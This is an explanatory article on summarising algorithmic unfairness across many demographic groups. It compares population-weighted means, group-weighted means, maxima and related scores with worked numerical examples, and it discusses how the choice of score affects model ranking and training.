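# Combining Unfairness Across Many Groups: Population-Weighted Mean, Group-Weighted Mean and Maximum

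## What are the three ways of combining group unfairness into one score?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people differently according to characteristics such as race, sex or age. In group fairness, a large part of the field, researchers compare how well a model performs for different demographic groups and count an unjustified difference as unfairness. Most of this work assumes only two groups, so there is one difference to report. Real populations contain many groups, and a model can treat each of them worse than some comparison group by a different amount. A single unfairness score has to combine these amounts. The obvious options are to average them over people, average them over groups, or take the largest.

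A summary score combines the unfairness of several groups into one number. Some researchers call it a "meta-metric", a term that comes from Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, compared all three ways of calculating the score while building a model to predict kidney failure, and noted that the literature has no consensus on how to judge fairness for several groups jointly.

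### From a classifier to a list of gaps

A classifier is a model that sorts people into two classes, such as patients it flags as likely to develop a disease and patients it does not. To check a classifier for fairness, an analyst first picks a base metric, the quantity to measure separately in each group. This could be accuracy or the true positive rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the model identifies. Clinicians call the true positive rate sensitivity. Nakamoto and colleagues chose it because a missed case of advancing kidney disease does more harm than a false alarm.

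To measure unfairness, the analyst compares a group's rate with a reference, which can be a chosen group, the whole population, or every other group in turn. The gap is the reference's rate minus the group's rate, so a positive gap means the group is worse off. If the model finds 80% of true cases in the reference group and 78% in another group, that group's gap is 0.02. For a base metric where high values are bad, such as a false positive rate, the analyst reverses the subtraction. Some researchers use the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference.

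With a reference group and only one other group, there is one gap and nothing to combine. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes two rules for combining comparisons between every pair of groups, which are to take the largest absolute difference or the mean over all pairs, and notes that both give the same result when there are two groups. With three or more groups, the results can differ. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, count K(K − 1)/2 pairwise gaps among K groups. In their test on US census data, they divided people by sex and race into ten groups, which gives 45 gaps for each model.

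Checking race and sex separately keeps the list of groups short, but it can miss unfairness to groups defined by both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. In a population split evenly by race (black or white) and, independently, by sex, a classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so neither check finds a gap, even though it accepts no black women. To catch this, an analyst has to check intersectional subgroups, which are defined by several attributes at once, and each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles their number.

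### The three formulas

Let U_g be the gap of group g, n_g its size, and K the number of groups, excluding the reference group. Suppose a model serves three groups of 8,000, 1,500 and 500 people, with gaps of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20.

| Summary score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | Σ n_g U_g / Σ n_g | (160 + 75 + 100) / 10,000 = 0.0335 |
| Group-weighted mean | Σ U_g / K | (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.09 |
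| Maximum | max U_g | 0.20 |

For the same model, the maximum is about six times the population-weighted mean. The population-weighted mean, 0.0335, is the average over the 10,000 people when each person is assigned their group's gap. The group-weighted mean, 0.09, is the average over the three groups, with each group counted equally. The smallest group contributes 30% of the population-weighted mean, 74% of the group-weighted mean and all of the maximum.

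Neither mean can exceed the maximum, and all three scores are equal if every group has the same gap. The two means differ in how far they can fall below the maximum. If no gap is negative, the group-weighted mean is at least the maximum divided by K, and the population-weighted mean is at least the maximum multiplied by the worst-off group's share of the population. In the example, these lower bounds are 0.067 and 0.01. The second shrinks towards zero as the worst-off group gets smaller.

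Other scores are possible. *Fair Enough* (2023), a work on evaluating language-processing models, connects the group-weighted mean and the maximum through the generalised mean, which raises each gap to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the group-weighted mean, and with p = 2 the example gives 0.12. As p grows, large gaps count for more, and the score approaches the maximum. If the average is weighted by group size, p = 1 gives the population-weighted mean.

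Of the three, the maximum has been used the longest in this literature. Monnier and colleagues found that work on intersectional fairness mostly reports the worst disparity, usually without discussing alternatives. Nakamoto and colleagues base their version on *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021), which uses a different formula. Ghosh and colleagues use no reference group and instead divide the lowest rate among all subgroups by the highest, so 1 means equality. In their illustration, the true positive rates run from 0.5 to 0.944, and the ratio is 0.53. The population-weighted mean of gaps is less familiar. Lum and colleagues tabulated six summary scores from research papers, open-source tools and ordinary statistics, and none of them weights groups by size.

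### Signed, absolute and cut-off gaps

All the gaps so far were positive, but a model often serves some groups better than the reference, which makes their gaps negative. An analyst can keep the sign, drop it by taking absolute values, or set every negative gap to zero. Suppose the group of 8,000 now has a gap of −0.02 and the other two gaps are unchanged.

| Summary score | Signed gaps | Absolute gaps | Gaps cut off at zero |
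|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 0.0015 | 0.0335 | 0.0175 |
| Group-weighted mean | 0.077 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With signed gaps, the population-weighted mean is only 0.0015, because the small advantage of 8,000 people cancels nearly all of the disadvantage of the other 2,000. A reader who saw only that figure would think the model was fair. The group-weighted mean is less affected here because the big group gets only a third of the weight, but gaps can still cancel completely. For example, two groups with gaps of 0.10 and −0.10 average to zero.

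Signed gaps cancel completely in the population-weighted mean when they are measured from the whole-population rate, the groups cover everyone exactly once, and the weights are the same counts that go into the overall rate. The mean is then zero for every model, however unfair, because weighted deviations from their own weighted average sum to zero. A population-weighted mean with that reference therefore needs absolute or cut-off gaps. Kearns and colleagues measure from the whole-population rate and take absolute values.

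A drawback of absolute gaps is that they treat an advantage as the same kind of unfairness as a disadvantage. In the table, the absolute version is 0.0335, the same as in the first example, where the largest group was worse off. The maximum has the same problem. If the largest gap belonged to a group that did 0.30 better than the reference, the absolute maximum would be 0.30 and would describe the best-served group. An auditor looking for any departure from equality may want to count advantages this way, but a health service worried about missed diagnoses in disadvantaged groups probably does not.

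Cutting off at zero answers the second kind of question. Nakamoto and colleagues do this when they choose between models, counting a group as unfairly treated only to the extent that its true positive rate falls below the reference group's. Their training penalty, however, keeps the sign, so it continues to reward the model for favouring the other groups after the gap has closed. Under a very heavy penalty, the model that minimises their training objective gives everyone in the reference group a predicted probability of 0 and everyone in the other groups a probability of 1. This is one reason to choose the final model with a score that stops at zero.

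### Why the two averages differ

The distance between the two means has an exact expression. Let n̄ be the average group size, Σ n_g / K, and let Ū be the group-weighted mean, Σ U_g / K. The covariance of size and gap across the K groups (with K as the divisor) is

Cov(n, U) = (1/K) Σ (n_g − n̄)(U_g − Ū) = (1/K) Σ n_g U_g − n̄Ū.

Divide both sides by n̄. Since K times n̄ is the total Σ n_g, the first term on the right turns into Σ n_g U_g / Σ n_g, the population-weighted mean. The second term turns into Ū. Therefore

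population-weighted mean − group-weighted mean = Cov(n, U) / n̄.

In the first example, the covariance is −188.3 and the average group size is 3,333.3, so the difference is −188.3 / 3,333.3 = −0.0565, which equals 0.0335 − 0.09. The population-weighted mean is lower than the group-weighted mean exactly when the covariance is negative, that is, when smaller groups tend to have larger gaps. It is higher when larger groups tend to have larger gaps. If size and gap are uncorrelated, the two means are equal, even if both size and gap vary widely.

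Medical statisticians face the same choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment instead of individuals. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* describes a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect over participants is 1.4, and the average over clusters is 3. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* explains that, for an effect measured as a difference, the two averages differ only if the effect varies with cluster size.

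Trial methodologists have since published consensus guidance, *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026), that asks investigators to state how they weight individuals and clusters, because leaving this out can make the research question ambiguous. It does not recommend a particular weighting. Fairness research has no equivalent rule, though it faces the same ambiguity. "The average gap is 0.09" means little unless the reader knows what the average is taken over.

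### What "size" counts

The symbol n_g is ambiguous in a second way. It most naturally means the number of people in the group, and accuracy is computed from all of them, but the true positive rate is computed only from those who have the outcome. Lum and colleagues point out that the number of people used to compute a group's rate depends on the base metric. Kearns and colleagues match their measure of size to the metric, counting all members when they compare acceptance rates but only members whose true label is negative when they compare false positive rates. Nakamoto and colleagues weight by all members, although their gap is a difference in true positive rates.

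Weighting true-positive-rate gaps by the number of people with the outcome makes the score equal to the excess missed cases per person with the outcome. Let m_g be the number of people in group g who have the outcome. The model misses m_g × (1 − the group's rate) of them. At the reference group's rate, it would have missed m_g × (1 − the reference rate). The difference is m_g U_g, the excess missed cases in that group. Adding these up across groups and dividing by Σ m_g gives the score.

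Suppose the disease affects 5% of the group of 8,000, 10% of the group of 1,500 and 20% of the group of 500, so 400, 150 and 100 people have it. With the original gaps of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, the excess missed cases are 8, 7.5 and 20, for a total of 35.5. Dividing by the 650 patients gives a score of 0.055, compared with 0.0335 when the weights count every member. The score is almost two thirds higher with the same model and gaps because the worst-served group also has the highest rate of the disease.

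If the outcome is equally common in every group, both weightings give the same answer. The rates were nearly equal in the kidney data, where about 7% of patients in each of the three groups progressed to kidney failure. They will often differ elsewhere, since unequal disease burden is a common reason to worry about fairness. When they differ, weighting by all members still gives the average gap of the groups people belong to, but that average does not measure how many cases were missed.

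### Overlapping groups

The formulas do not require each person to belong to exactly one group. Nakamoto and colleagues allow people to belong to several groups, to both a group and the reference group, or to none. Some patients in their data were both Black and Hispanic. The sum Σ n_g then counts memberships, so it can be larger or smaller than the number of people. The population-weighted mean counts someone in two groups twice and leaves out someone in no group. If an analyst lists women, Black people and Black women as three groups, each Black woman counts three times. The analyst may intend this, but the mean can then no longer be accurately described as an "average over people".

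Overlap affects the group-weighted mean differently, through K. Every group on the list has equal weight, so adding a subgroup that mostly repeats an existing group counts that group's gap roughly twice. The way the analyst draws the categories matters even without overlap. If the group of 8,000 is split into four groups of 2,000, each with the same gap of 0.02, the group-weighted mean drops from 0.09 to 0.055, though nobody's treatment has changed. The population-weighted mean stays at 0.0335 and the maximum at 0.20.

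Listing a group twice does not change the maximum. Dividing a group into subgroups can still raise it, because a subgroup may have a larger gap than the group that contains it, as black women do in the acceptance example. Subgroups also contain fewer people, so their measured gaps have more sampling error, which is the chance difference between the rate in a sample and the true rate.

### Where the score is used

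A summary score can be used at three stages of a model's life. One is training, where it becomes part of what the algorithm optimises. Nakamoto and colleagues add the penalty Σ λ_g n_g U_g to the usual prediction loss, where n_g is the size of group g, U_g is its gap, and λ_g sets how heavily that gap counts. If λ_g is the same for every group, the penalty is proportional to the population-weighted mean. If λ_g is inversely proportional to group size, the sizes cancel and the penalty is proportional to the group-weighted mean. For training, the gap is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities because yes-or-no decisions jump from one value to the other, which makes them awkward to optimise.

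Kearns and colleagues use a constraint. They look for the classifier with the fewest errors for which no group's gap, multiplied by the group's share of the population, exceeds a fixed limit. Applying the same limit to every group limits the largest of these weighted gaps, so this is training on a size-weighted maximum. One difference from using a penalty is that the user sets how much unfairness is tolerable, rather than how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in unfairness.

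A summary score also helps in choosing between finished models. Lum and colleagues observe that a developer who varies the settings of a neural network may have hundreds or thousands of candidates, too many to compare using bar charts of every group. Nakamoto and colleagues draw many sets of λ_g at random, fit a model with each set, and keep the model that does best on a weighted combination of accuracy and one of their three summary scores. The summary score is relative to that of a model trained without any penalty, so 1 means no improvement and 0 means that no group is behind the reference.

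The last stage is evaluation, when a developer publishes a figure or an auditor checks one against a threshold. Monnier and colleagues name auditing and policy compliance as tasks that need a single number, often in automated workflows where few people look at the context. A team can use a different score at each stage. It can train a model with a signed, population-weighted penalty, select it by the cut-off maximum, and report a group-weighted mean in a published table. A reader who sees only the table cannot tell which of these the developers were trying to reduce.

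## How far do the scores disagree about which model is fairer?

Suppose a developer has two models for the same three groups of 8,000, 1,500 and 500 people. Model A has gaps of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, as in the earlier example, and Model B has gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12. A is fairer by the population-weighted mean (0.0335 against 0.061), but B is fairer by the maximum (0.12 against 0.20). The group-weighted mean is 0.09 for both.

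### The wider family of scores

The three scores belong to a larger family, and its other members help to explain why they disagree.

| Summary score | Model A | Model B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 0.034 | 0.061 | A |
| Group-weighted mean | 0.090 | 0.090 | Tie |
| Generalised mean, p = 2 | 0.120 | 0.095 | B |
| Generalised mean, p = 2, weighted by group size | 0.052 | 0.065 | A |
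| Ordered weighted average, weights 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.120 | 0.102 | B |
| Share of gaps above 0.08 | 33% | 67% | A |
| Share of gaps above 0.15 | 33% | 0% | B |
| Variance of the gaps | 0.0093 | 0.0013 | B |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.12 | B |

When groups are weighted by size, the generalised mean approaches the maximum more slowly as p grows, because a group's share of the population enters the formula as its p-th root. With size weights, A is still fairer at p = 2, but B is fairer at p = 3 (0.070 against 0.075 for A). At very high p, even the weighted mean is close to the maximum.

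The power can also be negative. *Fair Enough* distinguishes three quantities a score can combine: each group's raw rate, its gap, and its ratio to the average. Higher raw rates are better, so a score that combines them needs a negative power to stress the worst-served groups. As the power approaches minus infinity, the score becomes the worst group's rate. One competition on classifying toxic comments used p = −5. Because many combinations are possible, *Fair Enough* recommends that researchers report the base metric, the quantity combined and the combining rule, with a reason for the rule.

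Monnier and colleagues use the Lq norm, which sums the powers of the gaps instead of averaging them as the generalised mean does. For a fixed list of groups, both rank models identically. But a norm with finite q tends to grow as an analyst adds groups, so it is poorly suited to comparing audits with different numbers of groups.

An ordered weighted average sorts the gaps by size and gives each rank a weight. Equal weights produce the group-weighted mean, and putting all the weight on the largest gap produces the maximum. The weights in the table lie between these, with half on the largest gap. A threshold share counts how many gaps exceed a limit and ignores by how much. If the limit is 0.15, a gap of 0.60 counts the same as one of 0.20. In the table, raising the limit from 0.08 to 0.15 reverses the ranking.

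Variance measures how much the gaps differ from each other, so it would be zero if all three groups were 0.30 behind the reference. An analyst who uses variance should include the reference group in the calculation or report the average gap beside it.

To check whether the unweighted scores must agree, we can compare running totals of each model's gaps, added from largest to smallest. The totals are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.27 for A, and 0.12, 0.22 and 0.27 for B. B's total is never higher than A's, so B is guaranteed to do at least as well on the group-weighted mean, the maximum, every generalised mean with p of 1 or more, and every ordered weighted average whose weights rise with the size of the gap. If the totals had crossed, some of these scores would have favoured A. The guarantee does not cover threshold shares, which can get worse when a large gap shrinks and a small one grows past the limit.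 It also does not cover size-weighted scores, which depend on which group has which gap.

### Inequality indices and mutual information

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed a measure of income inequality from economics, the generalised entropy index. They assign each person a benefit from the model's decision, such as 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Inequality over the whole population then splits exactly into a part within groups and a part between groups. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average benefit:

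Σ (n_g / n) [(μ_g / μ)^α − 1] / (α(α − 1)).

Here n is the number of people, μ_g is the average benefit in group g, μ is the average over everyone, and α is a constant other than 0 or 1. With α = 2, this is the population-weighted variance of the group averages divided by 2μ².

Speicher and colleagues proposed their index partly because earlier fairness measures ignored group sizes, even though sizes matter when estimating accuracy. In their example, two groups make up 70% and 30% of the people whose true label is negative. One classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller, and the other has the reverse. The gap between the groups is 0.2 for both classifiers, but the index is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

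The index is 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second only because the first makes more errors overall, not because the index puts more weight on a gap when the larger group suffers it. The weighted variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084 for both classifiers. But the index divides by the square of the average benefit, and the first classifier's extra errors lower its average benefit to 0.26, compared with 0.34 for the second. Many people would call this difference in overall error rate a difference in accuracy.

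The index also depends on whether it includes the reference group. Suppose the reference group's rate is 0.80 and the disease is equally common in every group. Over the three groups alone, the index is 0.0013 for model A and 0.0005 for B, so B is fairer. With a reference group of 10,000 people included, the values are 0.0009 and 0.0010, so A is slightly fairer. The ranking changes because the index now includes the gap between the reference group and the group of 8,000, which is larger under B.

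One advantage of the index is that crossing one division of the population with another, such as race with sex, never lowers its between-group part, as Speicher and colleagues prove. By contrast, dividing one group into four lowered the group-weighted mean from 0.09 to 0.055 in the earlier example. Speicher and colleagues also prove that minimising the between-group part alone can increase inequality within groups by enough to raise the total.

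An index's name does not show how it weights groups. Lum and colleagues' table of summary scores lists a form of the generalised entropy index that counts each group once. By contrast, *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses a variance taken over people, so small subgroups have little influence. Its score is the variance of the subgroups' mean predictions divided by the total variance of predictions. A score of 0 means every subgroup has the same mean prediction, and 1 means predictions vary only between subgroups.

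A further option is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group reveals about the outcome. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, apply it to any number of subgroups and any number of outcome classes:

I = Σ_g Σ_b P(g, b) log [P(g, b) / (P(g) P(b))],

where b is the outcome of interest, such as whether the model catches a true case. The value is zero only if the outcome is independent of the group. The formula can be rearranged as a sum over groups of P(g) times the divergence between that group's outcomes and everyone's. Mutual information is therefore a population-weighted average too, with a divergence in place of a gap. Lum and colleagues object to this whole approach on the ground that the strength of a statistical dependence does not show how large the performance differences are.

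### Comparison, weighting and aggregation

In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier and colleagues organise most of these options into three steps: comparison, optional weighting and aggregation. An analyst can compare every pair of subgroups or compare each subgroup with the average, using either differences or ratios, which gives four variants. Aggregation uses an Lq norm, an ordered weighted average or a threshold share. Mutual information skips the comparison step and works directly on the outcomes.

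Giving more weight to large subgroups reduces the influence of noisy estimates, while giving more weight to small ones draws attention to people a model may serve poorly. Monnier and colleagues add a third option for pairwise gaps, weighting each gap by the number of attributes on which the two subgroups differ. A gap between young white men and older non-white women would then count more than one between young white men and young white women.

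How far a group falls below "the average" depends on which average is used. Monnier and colleagues describe theirs as the mean performance of all subgroups, but their formula uses the true positive rate of the whole population, which large subgroups dominate. In model A, the three groups have rates of 0.78, 0.75 and 0.60. The smallest group, at 0.60, is 0.11 below the plain average of the three rates (0.71) but 0.17 below the population's rate (0.7665).

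### Four profiles with the same extremes

To test whether the choice of score matters, Monnier and colleagues first built five hypothetical profiles, each a set of true positive rates for four subgroups. One profile has equal rates, and every score ranks it as the fairest. The other four have unequal rates, each with a lowest rate of 0.1 and a highest of 0.9, so the largest pairwise gap is 0.8 in all four and cannot distinguish them. They then ranked the profiles by four other scores and got four different rankings. One profile was the fairest of the unequal ones by the L2 norm of pairwise gaps and the least fair by a threshold share. For every pair of unequal profiles, at least one score ranked the first as fairer and another ranked the second as fairer.

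It is easy to reproduce this with round numbers. The four profiles below also run from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Rates in the four subgroups | Largest pairwise gap | Mean pairwise gap | Quadratic mean of pairwise gaps | Share of pairwise gaps above 0.35 | Largest distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 83% | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 50% | 0.4 |
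| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 67% | 0.4 |

The first profile has the lowest quadratic mean and the highest share above the threshold. Because two of its subgroups are in the middle, only one pair has a very large gap, but almost every pair differs by a moderate amount.

Every subgroup in the third profile does at least as well as the corresponding subgroup in each of the other three. If these were four diagnostic models, no subgroup would do worse after a switch to the third. Yet the third profile ranks last by the largest distance from the average and third by the quadratic mean. The scores differ in how they describe inequality, but none of them reflects the fact that two subgroups could move from 0.5 to 0.9 without making any other subgroup worse off.

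### Seven models and a thousand random profiles

Monnier and colleagues then used real data, training seven standard classifiers on the UCI Adult dataset, a common benchmark for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used three kinds of support vector machine, a decision tree, and three methods that combine many trees, all with the default settings of the scikit-learn software library. They measured each model's true positive rate in ten subgroups defined by sex and race, and ranked the models by a range of scores.

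Each of the seven models was the fairest by at least one score, so a company could have justified choosing any of them by picking the right score. Several models were the fairest by one score and the least fair by another. The support vector machine with a radial kernel was the fairest by mutual information and by the largest pairwise gap, but the most biased by every threshold share. The decision tree did badly on the norms but was the fairest by the share of pairwise gaps above 0.2.

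Which method looks best can also depend on how fairness is balanced against accuracy. *Fair Enough* compares four methods for reducing bias in a system that predicts a person's profession from a biography. It keeps the fairness score fixed and varies the rule for picking each method's best version, such as the highest accuracy or the highest fairness within an accuracy limit. Each of the four methods wins under at least one of the seven rules.

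The Adult result shows that reversals happen. To estimate how often, Monnier and colleagues drew 1,000 random profiles for four subgroups and another 1,000 for eight, and compared the scores' rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of profiles that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Ignoring ties, two scores therefore reversed between 6.5% and 13.5% of pairs with four subgroups, and between 10.5% and 25.5% with eight. In another test with 2 to 20 subgroups, agreement mostly declined as the number of subgroups grew, with some exceptions.

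The scores usually agree on which of two random profiles is fairer, even with eight subgroups, but they can rank a single profile very differently. One profile's rank differed by 853 places out of 1,000 between two scores that both measure distance from the average, one adding up the distances and the other taking the largest. Changing the comparison step made less difference here. When both scores added up the gaps, one from the average and the other over all pairs, the largest shift was 285 places.

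It is uncertain how far these figures apply to real decisions, because real models do not produce random profiles. Candidate models for the same task usually learn from the same data and often do badly on the same groups, which might make the scores agree more. But a developer's final candidates may also be very similar, and then small differences between the scores could decide their order. The seven Adult models were untuned and of quite different types, so they are a poor guide to that final choice. Adult is also a single dataset, published in 1996.

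A more serious problem is that the Adult rankings use subgroup rates without error bars. Lum and colleagues point out that some race-by-sex groups in Adult have fewer than 50 members. The true positive rate counts only the members who earn more than $50,000. If a subgroup had ten such people in the test set, one extra correct prediction would raise its rate by 0.1, which is half the 0.2 threshold. Small samples tend to make most of these scores too high, and they could also have produced some of the reversals between models by chance.

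The experiments also cannot show how often the population-weighted and group-weighted means disagree, because the random profiles contain rates but no subgroup sizes. How often they disagree depends on whether small groups tend to have larger gaps, which only real data can show.

*Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that average and worst-case scores behave differently in a real system. The study covered likes and retweets received by about 175,000 Twitter users during 2021. For each day, the researchers calculated an average score, the mean absolute distance of the groups from their average with every group counted equally, and a worst-case score, 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group to the highest. They compared both with measures of inequality among all users, such as the Gini coefficient.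 The correlation was as high as 0.78 for the average score, for groups defined by two attributes, and weaker for the worst-case score. However, the average score is in units of likes and retweets and the worst-case score is a ratio, so the gap could reflect the choice between differences and ratios as well as the choice of aggregation.

### How the maximum became the default

The simplest way to extend a two-group fairness measure to many groups is to compare the two that are furthest apart, as Ghosh and colleagues argued in 2021. Their ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest works with existing fairness measures, and they stressed that practitioners could adopt it without changing their monitoring systems much. They also extended the idea to multiclass classifiers, rankings and continuous predictions. The ratio fits the American four-fifths rule for hiring, under which one group's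 selection rate should be at least 0.8 times another's.

The maximum has an advantage over the averages. If the largest pairwise gap is 0.05, no two groups differ by more than 0.05, whereas some groups can differ by more than that when the mean gap is 0.05.

Software has made it easier to keep using the maximum. In Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, the "difference" function returns the highest group rate minus the lowest unless the user asks for a comparison with the whole population. In R, yardstick's *demographic_parity* returns the largest pairwise difference by default. Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* measure compares the lowest and highest groups whenever there are more than two. *APFEx* (2025), which introduces a method for training fairer models, also measures success by the largest difference between any two intersectional subgroups. Researchers who want results comparable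 with earlier papers have a good reason to keep using the maximum, whatever its merits.

The drawback is that the score uses only two of the subgroup rates, the highest and the lowest. If there are ten subgroups, the other eight rates can move anywhere between those two without changing the score. If a developer halves the disadvantage of several subgroups but the worst one stays where it was, the score does not improve.

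Another weakness of the ratio version is that it depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. In Ghosh and colleagues' illustration, a model misses 50% of cases in one subgroup and 5.6% in another. The ratio of these miss rates is 0.11, while the ratio of the true positive rates is 0.53. The difference between the subgroups is 0.444 for either rate.

### Reporting several scores together

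One response is to use several scores instead of looking for a single best one. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, propose scoring medical models by the average, the maximum and the variance of the absolute gaps between every pair of subgroups. The average gives a general picture but can miss a single badly served subgroup, which is why they include the maximum. The variance is meant to show whether the unfairness is spread out or comes from a few extreme differences.

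The average pairwise gap can understate how far one subgroup is from the rest. Suppose one of K subgroups differs from all the others by d and the others are equal. Then K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairwise gaps equal d and the rest are zero, so the average is 2d/K. This is half of d with four subgroups and a fifth of d with ten.

Wastvedt and colleagues tested the scores on a model that an American health system used during the COVID-19 pandemic to identify patients at high risk of severe disease. They divided 3,519 patients into six subgroups by age (54 and under, or 55 and over) and race (white, Black, or other). Doctors had used the model to decide whom to transfer to a specialised hospital, and a transfer could change a patient's outcome. The researchers therefore estimated the error rates the model would have had if nobody had been transferred.

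Each score was tested by shuffling the subgroup labels at random many times, which simulates a model whose errors are unrelated to subgroup, and counting how often the real score exceeded the shuffled one by more than 0.1. The average and the maximum indicated unfairness, but the variance did not. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients.

The third score seems to add information here, but the threshold explains at least part of the result. A variance is in squared units, so a limit of 0.1 is much harder for it to exceed than for a gap. Suppose the three older subgroups share one error rate and the three younger ones share another, a distance d apart. Nine of the 15 pairwise gaps are then d and six are zero. The maximum is d, the average is 0.6d, and the variance, as Wastvedt and colleagues define it, is about 0.26d². Even before the shuffled value is subtracted, the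 maximum exceeds 0.1 when d is above 0.1, the average when d is above 0.17, and the variance only when d is above 0.62. A model could miss 70% of severe cases in one age group and 10% in the other, and the variance would still be below the limit. An analyst who reports all three scores needs a separate threshold for each, or should replace the variance with its square root.

Reporting two scores is a more modest version of the same idea. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one score for overall disparity and one for the worst gap between subgroups. A developer who reports the population-weighted mean and the maximum would publish 0.034 and 0.20 for model A, and 0.061 and 0.12 for model B. Readers could see that A is better for most people and B is better for the worst-served group, but they would still have to decide which matters more. Developers can't leave that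 decision open when training a model, because the training algorithm needs a single quantity to minimise.

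## What does training on each score do to average and worst-group outcomes?

A training algorithm changes the model to lower an objective. Whether a change lowers the objective depends on how much weight each person has, and people's weights differ greatly among the three scores. The effect is easiest to see if we replace each group's gap with its loss, defined here as its error rate, and combine the losses in the same three ways. Gaps are more complicated because they involve a reference group, which is discussed later.

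### The weight of one person

Under the population-weighted mean, one extra mistake raises the objective by 1/N, where N is the number of people. Under the group-weighted mean, the increase is 1/(K n_g), where K is the number of groups and n_g is the size of the person's group, so a mistake counts more in a small group than in a large one. Under the maximum, the increase is 1/n_g if the person belongs to the worst-off group and zero otherwise. The table gives these increases, or weights, as multiples of 1/10,000 for the earlier example with groups of 8,000, 1,500 and 500.

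| Objective | Weight of one person | In the group of 8,000 | In the group of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 1/N | 1 | 1 |
| Group-weighted mean | 1/(K n_g) | 0.42 | 6.7 |
| Maximum, if the group of 500 is worst off | 1/n_g or 0 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose a change to the model corrects 100 mistakes in the largest group and causes new ones in the smallest. The population-weighted mean improves if there are fewer than 100 new mistakes, and the group-weighted mean improves if there are six or fewer. The maximum gets worse with even one.

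These differences matter only if improving predictions for one group makes them worse for another. A model flexible enough to predict well for everyone can do well on all three objectives at once. As an extreme example, suppose a model must give everyone the same forecast, θ, of some quantity. The quantity is always 0 in a group of 8,000 people, and has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.2 in a group of 500. With squared error as the loss, the average loss is θ² for the large group and (1 − θ)² + 0.2 for the small group.

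| Objective | Best forecast | Loss in the group of 8,000 | Loss in the group of 500 | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 0.06 | 0.003 | 1.09 | 0.07 |
| Group-weighted mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Training on the group-weighted mean instead of the population-weighted mean more than halves the worst-group loss but nearly quadruples the average loss. Training on the maximum lowers the worst-group loss by another 0.09 and raises the average loss by another 0.10.

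### Minimising the maximum as a game

The maximum is awkward to minimise directly because the worst-off group can change as the model improves. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, treat the problem as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator divides a total weight of 1 among the groups, and the learner trains a model to minimise the weighted average of their losses:

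min over models, max over weights q, of Σ q_g L_g,

where L_g is the loss in group g. Against any fixed model, the regulator does best by putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss, so the learner is in effect minimising the maximum. The goal itself comes from Martinez and colleagues, whose algorithm, Diana and colleagues note, had no convergence analysis.

A regulator that moved all the weight at once would make training unstable. In the forecasting example, full weight on the small group leads to a forecast of 1, which leaves the large group worse off. Full weight on the large group then leads to a forecast of 0, which leaves the small group worse off, and the forecast swings between 0 and 1 forever. Diana and colleagues' regulator therefore shifts weight gradually. It uses the multiplicative-weights update, which multiplies each group's weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a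 step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Here is one round with η = 5. The weights start at the groups' population shares, and the current model has error rates of 22%, 25% and 40%.

| Group | Weight before | Error rate | exp(5 × error rate) | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 0.73 |
| 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 3.49 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
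| 500 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 7.39 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The smallest group's weight more than doubles. If the error rates never changed, the group would have 63% of the weight after four rounds. But the learner retrains after each round, which should lower the group's error and slow the growth of its weight.

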